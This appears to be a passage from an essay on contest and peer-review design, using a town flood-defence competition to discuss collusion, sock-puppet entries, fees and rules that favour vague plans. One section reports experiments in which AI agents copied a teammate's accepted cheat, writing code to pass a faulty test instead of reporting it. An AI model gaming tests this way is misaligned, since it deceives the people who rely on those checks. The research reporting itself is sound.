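A truce among all five finalists is harder to arrange because it mostly moves money from firms with sound plans to firms with flawed ones. Suppose each plan has a 50% chance of a decisive flaw, and rivals would expose every flaw without a truce. A firm that knows its plan is sound can expect $38,750 without a truce and $20,000 with one. If the firms have to agree before they know which plans are sound, each gains only $625 on average from the truce, by avoiding the 1-in-32 chance that every plan fails. The firms also save the cost of preparing critiques but give up the rewards, reducing the average gain to about $125 each.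 If the rewards came from the entrants' own bonds instead of the town, the firms as a group would lose nothing by giving them up, and each would gain about $1,125 from the truce.

Critics who haven't entered the competition can weaken any truce between competitors, because they have no entry for others to attack in return. If ten residents or retired engineers read a plan and each has an independent 10% chance of finding its flaw, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them finds it. The town has to pay them when they succeed, and its judge may have to review more weak objections.

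Some evidence suggests that people return favours in peer review without a formal agreement. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* describes a game in which members of six research laboratories submitted solutions to problems and reviewed one another's answers. When players could see who had reviewed them, each solution a player accepted raised by 2% the chance that others would accept that player's next solution. This effect did not appear when reviewers were anonymous. The effect is small and only just statistically significant, and cooperation could also make reviews more accurate, as the title indicates.

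Hiding critics' names from entrants would make favours and retaliation harder. The clerk would still know the names and could collect the bonds. But entrants could no longer point out that a critic had a grudge, so the clerk would have to check for grudges.

Larger arrangements are harder to spot. Olckers and Walsh describe collusion rings in academic reviewing, in which one researcher praises a second, who praises a third, who praises the first. Those rings leave a record of the praise, but if flood engineers agreed not to criticize each other's entries, the only sign would be an absence of critiques, which could also mean that nobody had found anything wrong.

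### One firm with several names

A firm can collude without trusting a partner by entering under several names. In a contest among 40 equally good plans, each firm has a 2.5% chance of winning. If one firm secretly submits a second plan of the same quality, its chance rises to 4.9%. Its two plans will also never attack each other. This matters most among the finalists. If one firm owned three of the five, each of its plans would have only two genuine rivals.

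In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) study contests in which anyone can open new accounts for free and build on the best published solution. They replayed the record of one track of QSB, a contest to speed up a defence against quantum attacks, under its published prize rules. The winner of one period could have collected $9,600 instead of $6,000 by splitting the same improvements between two accounts. They don't suggest that anyone did this.

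Paying for each improvement according to the progress it adds would remove that incentive, because two accounts would earn the same total as one. But when measurements contain random error, people can still resubmit useless changes until one appears to work. In Zanolini and Le's simulation, someone who submitted 100 useless changes made $6,172 on average. A fee of about $62 per submission cut that profit to roughly zero. Honest contestants paid about $124 each in fees and earned about $1,005.

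A fee works much less well for the town. A second plan of average quality adds $2,378 to a firm's expected prize, so a fee would have to be at least that high to deter one. That would take most of the $2,500 that an honest firm with one average plan expects to win. Checking who owns each company would be far cheaper. It would require some paperwork and could miss informal ties, but a fake engineering firm is much harder to create than a fake online account.

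False identities also limit how the town can reward concessions. Zanolini and Le prove a related result about paying people when others credit their earlier work. If the organiser can't tell honest credit from credit that people give their own second accounts, paying more for credit than lying costs will either reward fakes or penalise honest people.

A firm could also put a harmless pricing error in its plan, report it from a second account, concede it and collect a reward, all without involving the judge. The town could prevent this by making entrants pay critics for the errors they concede. If conceding costs $200 and losing a ruling costs a $1,000 bond, a firm that expects to lose still has a reason to concede, but it gains nothing by paying its own second account.

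### Silence can spread

People may also ignore one another's faults because everyone else does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a similar process in experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that rejected correct code. They could report the test, submit honest code and fail, or break the rules by writing code designed to pass it.

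Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of the cheats in one experiment, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

Warnings reduced cheating, especially when they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after a single cheat with no warning. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent had posted a warning, and to two when there had been two warnings. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in a shared record, 82% cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the record had no label.

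These agents were teammates, so the experiments show how an example spreads, not whether rivals would form a truce. They do suggest the town should be careful about the first fault it lets pass. If it accepts a plan that leaves out what happens in a power cut, other firms may leave this out next time and stop criticising rivals for doing so. Sealing critiques helps break truces but also delays warnings, so the town should publish all critiques and rulings at the end of each round.

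The choice of critics also matters. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. tbreak reports that in another experiment, 24 of 100 identical AI agents became whistleblowers when cheating spread, 14 cheated, and the rest didn't notice. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case with no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

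### Plans with little to attack

Even perfectly honest critiques can't identify the best plan. If they remove exactly the 20 flawed plans out of 40, a plan chosen at random from the remaining 20 has a 5% chance of being the best of them.

Critiques can also favour plans that claim very little. Suppose every claim has a 3% chance of being wrong. An ambitious plan with 40 claims has a 70% chance of containing at least one error, while a timid plan with five has a 14% chance. If the town prefers plans with no confirmed errors, it will usually prefer the timid one, even though both firms were equally careful.

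Here is an example with three plans. The net benefit is the flood damage a plan would prevent minus its cost.

| Plan | What it proposes | Confirmed error | Claimed net benefit | True net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Pumps, embankment and new drains for $8 million | Valves cost $150,000 more than stated | $6 million | $5.85 million |
| 23 | Clearing the old drains and raising one road for $3 million | None | $2 million | $2 million |
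| 31 | "Pumps of suitable capacity" for $7 million | None | $3 million | −$1 million on average |

Plan 31 has a 50% chance of preventing $10 million in damage and a 50% chance of preventing only $2 million, because its budget may not cover strong enough pumps. Rivals can't show that the pumps are too weak, because the plan doesn't specify them. (A plan can also be hard to attack because it is too complicated, as with the obfuscated arguments discussed earlier.)

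The first row of the next table uses a strict rule that removes every plan with a confirmed error, then picks the remaining plan with the highest claimed benefit. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Rule | Winner | Winner if plan 8 had not entered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Plan 31 | Plan 31 |
| Deduct the cost of each error instead of removing the plan | Plan 8 | Plan 31 |
| Allow repairs that add up to 2% to the cost | Plan 8 | Plan 31 |
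| Require every plan to specify its pumps | Plan 23 | Plan 23 |
| Have the judge compare the survivors on merit | Plan 23 | Plan 23 |

The town needs at least two remedies. It can save the best plan by weighing errors by severity or allowing repairs, but these don't expose the vague plan. To expose it, the town also needs to require specific claims or compare the surviving plans, neither of which can bring back a good plan it has already removed.

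The town should deduct what each error would cost it, not a fixed amount. If it deducted $500,000 for every error, ten trivial mistakes would put plan 8 behind plan 23. But the judge then has to estimate the cost of each error as well as confirm that the error exists, which takes more of her time. Critics will also be tempted to exaggerate the cost, as the students did with envelope quality. The town could require each critic to name a figure, and take the critic's bond if the figure is far too high.

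The valves add 1.9% to the cost of plan 8, just within the limit on repairs. If they added $200,000, or 2.5%, the town would lose a plan worth almost three times as much as plan 23. The limit discourages firms from submitting rough drafts, but it is a poor measure of whether a plan is still worth having. A better rule might allow larger repairs for honest pricing errors and charge the firm a fee for them.

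**The town could require specific claims.** If the firm behind plan 31 has to name its pumps, it can choose weak ones, which rivals can easily attack, or strong ones. If strong pumps add $2 million to the cost, the plan's net benefit is $1 million, and plan 23 beats it. The town could also credit a plan only with benefits that its specific claims support, so that a firm loses points for leaving something out. But more claims mean more disputes, and a list of required details written for pumps may not suit a plan that stores floodwater in parks.

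The judge can fully assess two plans for a final comparison in her six days, as long as the rulings take very little of that time. Working down the ranking usually leaves just about enough time, but if the town opens all 40 plans, she will have to shorten the assessments. Either way, the junior readers' ranking largely determines which two plans she compares, so a good plan that they underrate may never reach her.

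Unconventional plans are also at a disadvantage if rivals and readers share the same assumptions. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* argues that academic review tends to reward work that follows prevailing assumptions, and proposes adding prediction competitions. The town could give firms the rainfall from a past storm, keep the recorded water levels secret, and score each firm's predictions of them. A firm with an unconventional plan could then show that it understands the district without having to persuade its rivals. The engineer would still have to assess the plan, because accurate predictions wouldn't prove that it would work.
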